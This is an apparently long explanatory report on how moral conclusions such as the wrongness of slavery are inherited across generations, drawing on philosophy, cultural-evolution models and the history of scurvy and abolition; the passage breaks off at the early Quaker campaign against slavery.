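# Cumulative moral progress: how moral conclusions are inherited rather than rediscovered

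## What does it mean to say that moral progress is cumulative?

The claim that moral progress is cumulative means that societies improve morally because each generation starts from conclusions that earlier generations reached, and does not have to reach them again. For example, a fourteen-year-old pupil may be certain that slavery is wrong though she has never heard anyone defend it and could not say what slaveholders argued or how their opponents replied. She learned that it is wrong from her parents, her teachers and the law, and from the fact that everyone she knows agrees.

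In the eighteenth century, the French writers Turgot and Condorcet expected science and political freedom to strengthen each other. Hegel later argued that history moves towards freedom by its own logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, world wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage made such optimism about progress look naive in the twentieth century. The philosophers who have revived the subject in recent years defend a more limited kind of progress, which is possible but not inevitable, local, and compatible with serious setbacks. The claim that moral progress is cumulative is similarly modest, since it does not imply that history has a destination.

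Slavery here means chattel slavery, the legal ownership of a person as property that an owner can buy, sell and bequeath. This report calls the claim that slavery is wrong a background conclusion, meaning a moral claim that people in a society rely on without arguing for it. Rediscovery means working out a moral conclusion from first principles, without relying on what others concluded, which the pupil has not done.

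In *Is There Progress in Morality?*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson (2002) offers a starting point that he calls the Naïve Conception, on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. He notes that this doesn't require ranking all possible societies. Someone who knows that A is better than B can correctly call the move from B to A progress without knowing how C compares with either. Jamieson also rules out some trivial ways of meeting the definition. For example, a world does not make moral progress by gaining one extra, slightly happy person while everyone else stays as happy as before.

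People disagree about what makes a society better, and the definition doesn't settle the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jamieson begins with clear cases. He holds that any plausible measure must count the abolition of slavery, the reduction of poverty and the extension of liberty as progress, though he concedes that this list may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. That worry is not very pressing for slavery. In *Moral Progress*, Ruiz de Lira (2024) calls its wrongness "morally overdetermined" because utilitarian, Kantian, contractualist and virtue-based theories all condemn it, so refuting one would not overturn the verdict. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because modern philosophers have had strong reason to repair or discard any theory that permitted slavery.

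In this report, moral progress means a change for the better in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions, and moral regress means the loss or reversal of such a gain. The Naïve Conception is broader and would also count a good harvest, which makes a state of affairs better without changing beliefs, conduct or institutions. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter view, held by Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, that counts a change only if people brought it about by using or improving their moral powers. On that view, a tyrant's death from cancer is welcome but is not moral progress. This report does not add that requirement, because later generations can inherit a good institution whatever its founders' motives were.

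### Kept, built on, and beyond one generation's reach

The term "cumulative" comes from the study of culture, where it first described tools and techniques. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, quote the psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose account made the idea prominent. He describes how someone invents a primitive version of a tool or practice, a later user improves it, and others adopt the improvement, perhaps without change for many generations, until someone improves it again. Tomasello likens this to a ratchet, a device that lets a bar or cog move in only one direction.

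In this report, a gain is cumulative if it meets three conditions. Later generations must keep it, and they must also build on it. Mesoudi and Thornton mention meerkat pups that learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters had introduced. The pups keep the habit but don't build on it, so the tradition is cultural but not cumulative. Finally, the result must eventually go beyond what one person or generation could have reached alone. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the same point about both tools and social institutions.

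This last condition is the hardest to apply to morals. A bow or a kayak plainly exceeds what one person could devise from nothing, but it is less clear that "slavery is wrong" does. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks people could always have found the reasons against slavery through ordinary reasoning, though for a long time they didn't recognise them. But he thinks people living under feudalism could not have grasped the case for freedom of religion and expression, however well they reasoned, because they lacked the ideas of political legitimacy and individual autonomy it rests on. If Nagel is right, the idea of religious freedom itself meets the condition, while one person could have concluded that slavery is wrong. Even so, no generation alone could produce a society in which nearly everyone accepts that conclusion and the law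 enforces it.

The ratchet image fits morals well in one respect. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists norms and institutions among the things that accumulate. In *Ratcheting up the ratchet* (2009), Claudio Tennie, Josep Call and Tomasello trace human accumulation partly to teaching, the wish to conform, and the punishment of people who don't conform, all of which are prominent in moral upbringing.

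Moral progress fits the model of cumulative culture less well in another respect. Mesoudi and Thornton require that each change improve some measure of performance, such as the sharpness of a blade. Learners can see who is doing well and copy them, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that this can improve a technique even when nobody understands why it works. A hunter can see which neighbour brings home more meat, but people can't see as easily who has the better view of slavery, and they may copy a slaveholder because he seems successful.

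### A cure that Britain lost

The ratchet image is also misleading because gains can be lost, even in science. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind compared six treatments for scurvy in twelve sailors and found that citrus fruit cured it. According to Ulrich Tröhler's history for the James Lind Library, a collection of commentaries on how doctors have tested treatments, the Admiralty approved a general issue of lemon juice only in 1795, 42 years after Lind published his result. The lemon juice then sharply reduced scurvy. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810, according to an essay on the blog Idle Words (2010).

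In 1860 the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, mainly to buy from British plantations. The two fruits had similar names, and limes were more acidic, and people thought acidity prevented scurvy. But fresh lime juice is only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as lemon juice, and the navy destroyed much of its remaining power by keeping it in open tanks and running it through copper pipes. Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages so much that most sailors reached fresh food before they could fall ill. In 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole, and scurvy struck half of his sledging party within five weeks. Men who had stayed on the ship and taken their juice every day also fell ill.

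Doctors drew the reasonable conclusion that citrus did not work, and many came to believe that scurvy was a slow poisoning by tainted meat. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an unsigned medical article, asked whether the sailors' juice was "a mere fetich" and described an experiment in support of the meat theory. Monkeys fed meat from a freshly opened tin stayed free of scurvy, while those fed from a tin left open for days developed what looked like the disease. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (Armston-Sheret, 2024) describes how, during preparations for Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, the hygiene committee worried above all about preserved meat. Scott's men got scurvy anyway. According to *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (Guly, 2011), doctors did not generally accept that the cause was a missing vitamin until about 1920,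 and some held out until chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

By 1867 the law required citrus juice on every British vessel, so Lind's remedy for scurvy had not been forgotten in the ordinary sense. But the navy had replaced lemons with limes, and because nobody knew why lemons cured scurvy, nobody could tell that limes were a poor substitute. A moral conclusion could be lost in the same way if a pupil remembered that slavery is wrong but failed to recognise forced labour under another name. The comparison has limits, because sick sailors eventually forced doctors to look again, and it is not obvious what would do the same for a moral error. Still, John Gray, the political philosopher who denies that moral gains accumulate, needs more than examples of lost moral gains, because medicine is cumulative even though it lost a cure for half a century.

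### Three claims that need different evidence

"We inherit our morality" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One claim is that people acquire most of their moral beliefs from others and seldom by their own reasoning. Psychologists and sociologists can test this. It gains support if children's convictions follow those of the people around them, if convictions shift when schooling or law shifts, and if people who are sure of a conclusion struggle to name any argument that persuaded them. It loses support if children with very different upbringings arrive at the same judgements. Moral psychologists have found that people often reason in search of arguments for judgements they already hold, but this is weaker evidence for the claim than it may seem. It suggests that the reasoning came after the judgement, but the judgement could have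 come from either other people or evolved tendencies.

Another claim is that moral progress accumulates because people inherit their moral beliefs. This is a claim about historical causes, and it does not follow merely from the claim that people inherit those beliefs. A planter's son in eighteenth-century Jamaica also inherited his view of slavery from his parents, the church and the law. Inheritance passes on errors as readily as insights, so anyone who thinks it makes progress accumulate must explain why improvements would last longer or spread further than mistakes. Hanno Sauer tries to do this in his theory of moral progress.

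Historians can test the cumulative claim by looking for gains that outlived the people who argued for them, later reformers who took an earlier reform as their premise, and gains that disappeared where teaching or law broke down. They also have to rule out other explanations. Peter Singer credits reasoning with much of moral progress, which would make rediscovery more common than the cumulative claim allows. Julia Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019), argues that moral progress comes mainly from changes in the social and economic conditions under which people judge and act. If prosperity caused most moral progress, each generation might be decent because it was comfortable, and inheritance would matter much less.

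The remaining claim is that the pupil does not just believe but knows that slavery is wrong, although she has learned it only by moral testimony, that is, on the word of others. No survey could settle this, because it depends on what knowledge requires, but evidence about whether her sources are reliable still bears on it indirectly. Moral progress itself raises a doubt about their reliability, since the planter's son felt as certain as the pupil does and was wrong. Sauer and colleagues set out the general worry, which philosophers call a pessimistic induction. If there has been moral progress, earlier generations were deeply wrong about matters on which they felt sure, so how can the present generation rule out that it is deeply wrong too?

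### Whether there have to be moral facts

None of this requires first deciding what morality is. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, and that moral progress consists in discovering them. On their view, the pupil knows that slavery is wrong if it is wrong and she believes it on a good enough basis. People can then inherit moral discoveries they did not make, as students learn chemistry from textbooks.

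Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, but many of them can still say that some moral outlooks are better than others. The philosopher Philip Kitcher treats morality as a tool that human groups developed to deal with problems of living together, above all the failure to consider one another's interests. On his view, progress is "progress from" a problem, not "progress to" a fixed goal. A solution is justified if everyone it affects would endorse it in a conversation with full information and mutual sympathy. Knowing that slavery is wrong would then mean something like reliably grasping that no such conversation could end in endorsing it. Such solutions can pass from one generation to the next just as facts can.

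This neutrality has limits. Some anti-realists think that moral judgements are not beliefs, or that none is ever true. They can accept that people inherit moral attitudes, but not that they inherit moral knowledge. Cultural relativists, who think that each culture can judge only by its own standards, have trouble with the word "progress" itself. Realism is disputed too. Michael Huemer argues that the recent worldwide turn against slavery, torture and conquest is best explained by people shedding biases that had hidden moral facts from them. His critics reply that liberal norms spread because they offer safety and make cooperation easier, whether or not they are true. The claim that moral progress is cumulative could be true whichever side is right.

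### Beliefs, norms and institutions can improve separately

Moral progress takes forms other than a change in belief, and they need not happen at the same time. In the best-known picture of progress, Singer's expanding circle, people extend moral concern from family and tribe to nation, humanity and animals. The philosopher Rafael Ruiz, who also publishes as Ruiz de Lira, thinks this picture is important but badly incomplete. In *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), he separates the circle's width, meaning who counts at all, from its depth, meaning how much each one counts. He points out that women usually had some moral standing, so much of the progress in their treatment came from giving more weight to people already inside the circle.

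Ruiz also lists gains that have little to do with the moral circle. Societies acquire better moral concepts, such as a fuller understanding of consent. They find better methods of moral reflection, for instance by letting more people take part in it. They change their priorities, caring less about honour and purity and more about harm and freedom. They begin to condemn some things that once seemed morally neutral, such as casual sexual harassment, and stop condemning homosexuality and interracial relationships. And they build institutions that make moral conduct "reliable rather than heroic", so that a worker who reports a crime at her firm has legal protection and does not need exceptional courage.

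Moral progress sometimes means dropping an inherited conclusion, as when a generation stopped condemning interracial marriage. This fits awkwardly with any simple picture of accumulation. Retention is the share of one generation's moral conclusions that the next one keeps. High retention does not prove progress, because a society that kept every moral conclusion it received would keep the bad ones too.

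People can also keep up a practice for a long time after they come to believe it is wrong. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that many people in China thought footbinding was wrong long before it ended, and that shame and honour finally moved them to give it up. In such cases, what stops people from changing is often a social norm, a rule they follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. A parent may think the rule is cruel and still obey it. Similarly, many people in Western countries today think factory farming is hard to justify, but most of them still eat what it produces.

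Institutions can also improve before people's beliefs do. Hanno Sauer's *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) recommends using institutions to secure moral gains that human psychology would otherwise prevent. Europe's long decline in murder, which began around 1450, may be an example. Buchanan and Powell attribute it largely to early modern states becoming better at keeping the peace, not to people becoming less inclined to kill one another. Children born in these states inherited courts and constables, regardless of what their parents had taught them about revenge.

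## Why does no generation work out its morality from first principles?

A child born into a state with courts and constables does not have to invent them. People who think that morality accumulates make the same claim about moral conclusions, and they add that the child could not have worked out most of them even if she had tried. Their argument has four steps:

1. One life gives a person too little time and experience to work out more than a small part of the morality that her society lives by.
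2. Many moral conclusions rest on facts, on the testimony of other people and on social trials that no one person could repeat.
3. The conclusions that earlier generations hand down are, on the whole, at least as sound as those a person would reach without them.
4. So a person who started afresh would end up with fewer sound conclusions than one who began with what others had concluded.

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Defenders tend to leave it unstated, perhaps because it looks obvious to people living in a decent society. But someone who inherits a thousand conclusions, most of them cruel, is worse placed than someone who has worked out ten good ones herself.

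### Kant, Burke and Mill

In the second thesis of "Idea for a Universal History" (1784), Immanuel Kant argued that human beings can fully develop their capacity for reason only as a species, never as individuals. Reason does not work by instinct, he wrote, but needs trial, practice and instruction, so one person would have to live enormously long to make full use of it. Since lives are short, it takes a long and perhaps endless series of generations, each passing its insight to the next. In the third thesis, Kant admitted he was puzzled that earlier generations seem to toil only so that later ones can live in the finished building.

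A month later, in the same Berlin magazine, Kant published his essay on enlightenment, which urges readers to have the courage to use their own understanding without another's guidance. The two essays can be reconciled, because a person can check a conclusion she would never have found, just as a student can follow a proof she could not have devised.

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that people should not rely on their private reason alone, because he suspected that each person's stock of it was small. They would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He was defending what he called prejudice, meaning judgements that people hold before they reflect on them, and he said that he cherished prejudices more the longer they had lasted. That is a bad rule for finding sound conclusions, because in 1790 slavery was older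 than the British constitution. Burke himself did not apply the rule to slavery, since about ten years earlier he had drafted a code to regulate slavery and the slave trade with a view to ending them gradually.

In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill answered critics who complained that nobody has time, before acting, to calculate how an action will affect everyone's happiness. Mill replied that people had been learning how different kinds of action turn out for the whole past of the human species. He compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, the yearly tables of the positions of the sun, moon and stars that sailors used to find their place at sea. Navigation is still based on astronomy, he argued, even though sailors go to sea with the tables "ready calculated".

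Mill's comparison of inherited morality to a nautical almanac improves on Burke's in one way, because an almanac can be corrected. Mill said plainly that the received moral code had no divine right and that people still had much to learn. But astronomers can check their tables against the sky, and a captain who relies on a bad table ends up in the wrong place. A planter who was wrong about slavery lost nothing by the error, and the enslaved people it harmed had no say in revising the moral code.

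### How much one person could work out

Even René Descartes, who set out to doubt everything he had learned, still relied on inherited morals while he did so. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he explained that a man who pulls down his house needs somewhere to live while it is rebuilt. He therefore adopted a provisional moral code, whose first maxim was to obey the laws and customs of his country.

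Working out morality also takes experience, which cleverness cannot replace. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become excellent at geometry but do not seem to become practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particular situations and becoming familiar with them takes years. The philosopher Erich Jones bases an argument on the related observation that there are no moral prodigies.

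No generation has time to work out its whole morality because it relies on so many conclusions, even though people could reach some of them quickly. A bright adolescent who had never heard slavery discussed might decide in an afternoon that it was wrong to own people. But in one morning a hospital nurse relies on the rules that patients may refuse treatment, that their records are private, that a bribe must not move anyone up the queue and that a dying man should hear the truth if he asks for it. She might have been able to work out any one of these, but not all of them along with everything she relies on as a parent, a neighbour and a voter.

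The rule about telling the truth to the dying also shows how much moral conclusions depend on other people's testimony and on changes in the facts. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about nine in ten preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey at Rochester, New York, in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. In between, treatments had improved, and patients had made it clear that most of them wanted to know. A careful, well-meaning doctor reasoning alone in 1961 about what kindness required could still have got the answer wrong, because he was guessing what his patients would say.

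Social trials are harder still for one person to reproduce. Many people in Britain once thought it would be unjust to stop hanging murderers, since innocent people would die without the fear of hanging. Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969. A later Briton who opposes hanging relies on that trial and similar ones in other countries, whether she knows it or not, because she could not have learned their results by reasoning alone.

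However, step 2 shows only that people must inherit evidence, which leaves open whether they must also inherit moral conclusions. Someone could accept all the facts from others and still insist on doing the moral reasoning herself. She could read the surveys of patients and the murder statistics, ignore what everyone else had concluded from them, and draw her own conclusions.

In practice, inherited evidence is hard to separate from inherited moral conclusions. People gathered testimony about the treatment of cancer patients because some of them already suspected that the usual practice was wrong, and much of the evidence that later generations inherit was collected because an earlier moral conclusion made it seem important. The rationalist also has limited time, so she could work through only a few questions this way and would have to take other people's word on the rest.

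### Aristotle on natural slavery

Aristotle's mistake about slavery is a useful test of the argument because nobody can blame it on a weak mind or a lack of interest in ethics. In the first book of the *Politics*, he argued that some people are slaves by nature, and that they are better off with a master because they can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves.

Aristotle knew the case against this. He reported that some people thought slavery contrary to nature, a product of law and force, and therefore unjust. He partly agreed, because he thought it wrong to enslave someone who was not a natural slave just for being on the losing side in a war. He also admitted that the bodies of slaves and free people often did not differ in the way he thought nature intended. His theory held that natural slaves could not deliberate, but running a bank requires deliberation,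 and a generation earlier Pasion had risen from banker's slave to one of the richest bankers in Athens.

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Nigel Pleasants asked whether moral enhancement would have led Aristotle to see that slavery was wrong. Moral enhancement is the proposal to improve people's moral dispositions directly, for example with drugs that strengthen empathy or the sense of fairness. Pleasants thinks it would not have helped, because Aristotle's moral capacities were sound but his society treated slavery as ordinary and necessary. In his wider work on abolition, Pleasants argues that people come to see an entrenched institution as wrong once they can see a workable alternative. For slavery, that alternative was wage labour. Aristotle himself remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but he meant this as a fantasy.

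A more compassionate Aristotle would probably have been a kinder master, though he may have been fairly kind already, since the will that Diogenes Laertius preserves frees several of his slaves. It is much less clear that he would have stopped believing in natural slavery, because he thought the arrangement was good for the slave.

Aristotle's error about slavery is good evidence that reasoning ability is not enough to reach the right moral conclusion, since a fourteen-year-old today who knows slavery is wrong is not a better reasoner than he was. But his usual method in ethics was to collect the opinions of the many and the wise and then sort out the conflicts among them, so he relied heavily on inherited views, and on slavery they misled him. The case therefore supports the claim that one person can do little alone, but it also counts against the claim that what people inherit is mostly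 sound.

Alcidamas, an orator of Aristotle's century, declared that nature had made no one a slave. He had access to no facts that Aristotle lacked. If one Greek could reach the right conclusion, a lack of time and experience does not explain why so few Greeks held it. They lacked a society that had already adopted the conclusion and could pass it on to them.

### Where gains are kept

If Aristotle's mind was not the problem, it would be odd to credit later progress to better minds. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), credits it to institutions. He argues that a society's moral gains accumulate only if it stores them outside individual heads and enables the next generation to retrieve them.

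Societies store moral conclusions in laws, offices, customs and shared practices, which Sauer describes as a socially extended mind. When people find a better way of living together, they build it into their surroundings, and it no longer depends on anyone remembering why it was better. Sauer thinks individual minds store moral conclusions poorly. As far as they are concerned, he writes, each generation "goes back too far to the moral drawing board".

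Sauer suggests that a very progressive modern liberal sent back in time to a morally backward place would take up its bigoted attitudes and abhorrent practices in a disconcertingly short time. He also imagines a medieval person taking part in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage. Sauer suspects that medieval volunteers would have behaved about the same as modern ones. If so, people today are no better as individuals than their ancestors, and the improvement lies in the society around them.

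Both thought experiments are guesses, and Sauer offers them as illustrations. The one about Milgram is weaker, because obedience to an experimenter in a laboratory is a narrow measure of moral character. In the other, the time traveller's age matters. A child sent back at three would surely grow up with the views of those around her, but an adult of forty might keep her horror of slavery for life and learn to keep quiet about it. Some people in slave societies also refused to own slaves, so surroundings do not fully determine people's moral views.

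On retrieval, Sauer calls infants moral apprentices. He draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that adults moralise all the time. Much of their casual talk is about what other people did and whether they should have done it, and children hear this before they can take part in it. Children also test what they can get away with, try out excuses to see which ones count, and moralise at others, who respond. On Sterelny's account, they learn by doing, in a setting that other people have already filled with examples marked as right or wrong. Sauer adds, following the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, that children learn from their parents, other elders and their peers.

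Step 3 still needs an explanation of why a society would store improvements rather than mistakes. Sauer argues that the filters through which each generation passes its morality to the next are not morally neutral. Societies that grow have to cooperate with more kinds of people, and they tend to admit more of them on fair terms. People try out new ways of living, and their success shows others that the old restrictions were unnecessary. Scientific findings discredit beliefs about inborn differences between groups. Bad arrangements also provoke resistance, and Sauer takes as his slogan Ralph Waldo Emerson's line that things refuse to be mismanaged for long.

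These filters are plausible, but they are slow and can select for worse norms. Slavery lasted for thousands of years. Larger societies had more use for slaves, at least for a while, and nineteenth-century scientists argued both for and against racial hierarchy. Sauer also holds, as Burke would have, that societies mostly do best by letting their moral culture evolve without interference, because even the cleverest designer could not plan the most useful institutions. But legislators and armies abolished slavery on purpose, so deliberate interference has succeeded on a very large scale at least once.

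### A toy model of retention

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on keeping what earlier generations found. What follows is a toy model, which means that its numbers are invented and it serves only to make the reasoning exact. Suppose one could count a society's sound moral conclusions. Let *r* be retention, the share of them that the next generation keeps, and let *d* be the number of new ones that each generation adds. Then:

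next stock = *r* × stock + *d*

Each generation loses a share 1 − *r* of the stock. Growth stops when the losses equal the additions, so the stock has a ceiling of *d*/(1 − *r*). Here is what happens when each generation adds two conclusions and the society begins with none:

| Retention | Ceiling | Stock after 10 generations | Stock after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
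| 0.98 | 100 | 18 | 64 |

With a retention of zero, each generation starts from scratch. It finds two conclusions, which are lost when it dies, so the society never has more than two, however long it lasts. With a retention of 0.9, the same society ends up with twenty, though its people are no cleverer and work no harder.

The difference between retention rates of 0.9 and 0.98 has little effect at first. After ten generations, or roughly three hundred years, the more retentive society is only five conclusions ahead. Most of its advantage comes much later, so an observer comparing the two societies over a century or two could easily miss it.

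The model does not show that retention always matters more than discovery. At a retention of 0.9, a society can double its ceiling either by finding four new conclusions per generation instead of two or by cutting its losses from a tenth to a twentieth. But at zero retention, doubling the discoveries only raises the total from two to four.

The ceiling depends on the doubtful assumption that the number of new conclusions stays the same however many a society already has. If moral progress is cumulative, some new conclusions come out of old ones, as when reformers who took the wrongness of slavery for granted went on to ask about other kinds of unfree labour. Suppose retention is 0.9 and each generation also derives one new conclusion for every twenty it holds. The ceiling then rises from 20 to 40. If each generation derives one for every ten, the derived conclusions exactly replace the lost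 ones and the two fresh ones increase the total every generation, so there is no ceiling.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, tested a richer version of this idea on culture in general. Each simulated group began with two of ten possible basic traits. A trait could be any skill or practice. At each step, the group invented another basic trait, combined two traits it already had, modified one, or lost one. Lewis and Laland ran each group for 5,000 steps and varied how likely each event was.

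The rate of loss alone explained 75 per cent of the variation in how rich and complex the culture became, compared with 30 per cent for combination and about 10 per cent for modification. The rate of fresh invention made no significant difference. Culture accumulated only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, and accumulation increased sharply when losses fell from 50 to 40 per cent. The other rates affected how the number of traits grew. It levelled off where groups relied mainly on fresh invention, but could grow exponentially where they mostly combined and modified existing traits.

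That fits the toy model well, but the percentages are weak evidence. Every event in the main simulations either adds a trait or removes one, so culture predictably fails to build up when more than half of the events are losses. Loss was still the most important factor, though, when Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently. The low score for fresh invention is also partly a result of the set-up, since a group that already has all ten basic traits has nothing left to invent. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that their model cannot represent a heroic inventor who creates something complex from nothing, but they regard such inventors as rare in the history of technology. A moral equivalent would be someone like Alcidamas, whose conclusion did not last.

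### A toy model of teachers

The other toy model is about how retention of a single belief, say that slavery is wrong, could ever be high. Suppose everyone in a society holds the belief, each child learns it from one teacher, and a child whose teacher holds it has a 0.9 chance of picking it up. In the next generation 90 per cent hold it, then 81 per cent, then 73 per cent. After ten generations the share is about 35 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero.

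Now give each child two teachers, who hold or lack the belief independently of each other. If *x* is the share of teachers who hold it, the chance that a child fails to learn it from one of them is 1 − 0.9*x*, and the chance that she fails with both is that number squared. So the share in the next generation is:

*x*′ = 1 − (1 − 0.9*x*)²

This settles at just under 99 per cent. The only change is that the second teacher corrects most of the first teacher's failures, and teaching is no more accurate than before.

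The equations come from *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010) by Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, who were mainly interested in how animals pass on habits. They proved the general rule that a trait can last only if *p* × *n* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance that one lesson succeeds and *n* is the number of teachers. This is impossible with one teacher, since nobody copies perfectly, and with two it requires a success rate above one half.

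A success rate of 0.9 may be too high for moral teaching. Enquist and colleagues note that human cultural transmission is rarely that accurate, judging by how closely learners resemble those they learn from. At a rate of 0.6, two teachers keep the belief going in about 56 per cent of people, and it takes three to reach 90 per cent. Parents, aunts, schools, churches, newspapers and friends who all teach the same thing might look redundant, but the belief would need several of them to stay widespread.

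They also asked whether individual discovery could make up for having only one teacher. With one teacher and a success rate of 0.9, about 47 per cent of those who failed to learn the belief would have to work it out for themselves to keep 90 per cent of the population convinced. But a belief that almost half of people can find unaided hardly needs teaching. If only one in ten could find it, the share of people convinced would settle at about 53 per cent. A society that relied on parents and private reflection could therefore keep a moral conclusion as a common opinion, but would struggle to make it one that nearly everyone takes for granted.

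### What the models leave out

Neither model depends on whether a belief is true. The equation for two teachers applies equally to the belief that some people are slaves by nature. If 1 per cent of people held that view and each child had two teachers, about 93 per cent would hold it ten generations later. Similarly, Lewis and Laland made less useful traits more likely to disappear in their simulations, but groups that lost few traits and modified many still kept a large number of poor ones.

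The model also leaves out conflict between teachers. A teacher either passes on the belief or passes on nothing, so a single abolitionist uncle is enough to convert a child. A real child in a slaveholding family would hear her father's arguments for slavery far more often than her uncle's arguments against it. Once teachers can pass on opposite beliefs, extra teachers help only if most of them agree. This is a serious gap because the moral conclusions people most want to preserve are often ones that somebody has an interest in denying.

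Finally, the teachers in the model are independent, and real teachers often aren't. A government that controls the schools may also control the newspapers and frighten the parents. If a child's two teachers always agree because both get their views from the same place, the second adds little more than repetition, and the share who hold the belief falls by 1 per cent in each generation. Enquist and colleagues found the same for repeated lessons from a single teacher. The decline is slow but nothing stops it, so 90 per cent still hold the belief after ten generations and half after about seventy.

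All the channels can also fail suddenly and together. If a whole generation grows up without the belief, the equation gives a share of zero for that generation and every later one, however many teachers there are. The belief can then return only if someone brings it in from elsewhere or works it out again, though rediscovery is a poor way to maintain a morality from day to day.

### What a new society would rebuild

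Claidière and Sperber (2009) argue in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture* that imitation is not faithful enough to keep animal traditions stable, so something else must help. In humans, an obvious candidate is shared psychology. People forget or garble what they hear and fill the gaps with whatever comes naturally, which tends to be much the same each time. If moral conclusions work this way, a society could keep them for centuries even if each generation inherited little of them.

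The anthropologist Manvir Singh's *Subjective selection, super-attractors, and the origins of the cultural manifold* (2025) starts from a thought experiment by an earlier anthropologist, Robin Fox, about a group of people with no culture who settle on a remote island. Fox expected that within a few generations of acquiring language, their descendants would have marriage, property, taboos, myths, dancing and ways of settling disputes. Singh calls complex practices like these, which societies everywhere reliably develop, super-attractors.

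He calls his explanation subjective selection. People everywhere want roughly the same things, such as food, status, security and healthy children. They try out practices and keep those that seem to work. The selection is subjective because it depends on whether people judge a practice effective, so a healing ritual can survive for centuries without curing anyone. Since people have similar goals and judge success in similar ways, they end up with similar practices, even if they have never met.

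*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Singh's article with more than two dozen commentaries in July 2026. One of them, *Moral progress as a counter-attractor* (2026), argues that Singh can explain convergence but that subjective selection alone cannot account for moral progress. It describes the expansion of moral status to more people and the decline of cruel punishment as principled departures from narrow self-interest, and credits them to empathy, deliberate reflection that overrides first reactions, and supporting institutions.

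The objection helps separate the moral conclusions people reach naturally from those for which inheritance matters most. Fox's islanders would probably rebuild rules against murder within the group and some way of dealing with thieves, and nobody needs a theory of inheritance to explain why societies have those. They would be much less likely to rebuild the conclusion that no one may own another person. Many societies with no contact with one another developed some form of slavery, and very few seem to have abolished it without outside influence.

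But the commentary may concede too little to Singh. It treats the expansion of moral status as a departure from self-interest, which is not always true. Enslaved people wanted their own freedom, and a theory that people keep whatever serves their goals can account for this if it also specifies whose goals prevail. Several commentators pressed Singh on power and influence, as he acknowledged in his reply.

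Another commentary, *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, suggests a different repair. Singh treats people's basic goals as products of evolution, but the commentary argues that goals are also partly cultural, and that people learn them from one another and build them up over time. If that is right, later generations could judge their institutions partly by the wish that nobody should be a slave, including strangers they will never meet. Subjective selection could then favour abolition, but only in a society whose members had already inherited that wish.

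## How did the wrongness of slavery become a conclusion that needs no argument?

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and enslaved people sometimes rebelled against it, but there was no lasting campaign to end it until the British one began in the eighteenth century. Brown takes this as a sign that abolition was not bound to happen, because an inevitable change should have begun independently in several places.

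People in earlier centuries could accept slavery without thinking it was good. The historian Alec Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, compares their attitude to the way people regard poverty, as a misfortune that some individuals escape but nobody can abolish. Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, and 10 to 15 per cent of them died on the voyage. Yet in 1742 Jacobus Capitein, a Dutch Reformed minister who had himself been enslaved as a child in West Africa, published a defence of slavery that went through five editions within a year. He argued that the Christian gospel promised freedom of the soul, which was compatible with bondage of the body. He treated slavery as something he had to work around, and hoped his argument would persuade slaveholders to stop obstructing missionaries.

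### A rule among Quakers

The Quakers, a Protestant group that began in England in the 1650s, believed that every person had access to an "Inner Light", and they distrusted wealth and rejected violence. But many of them owned slaves. A few Pennsylvania Quakers protested against slavery in 1688, but for decades anyone who kept raising the subject looked like a crank. In the 1730s Benjamin Lay, a strict vegetarian in home-made clothes, burst into a Quaker meeting dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice.

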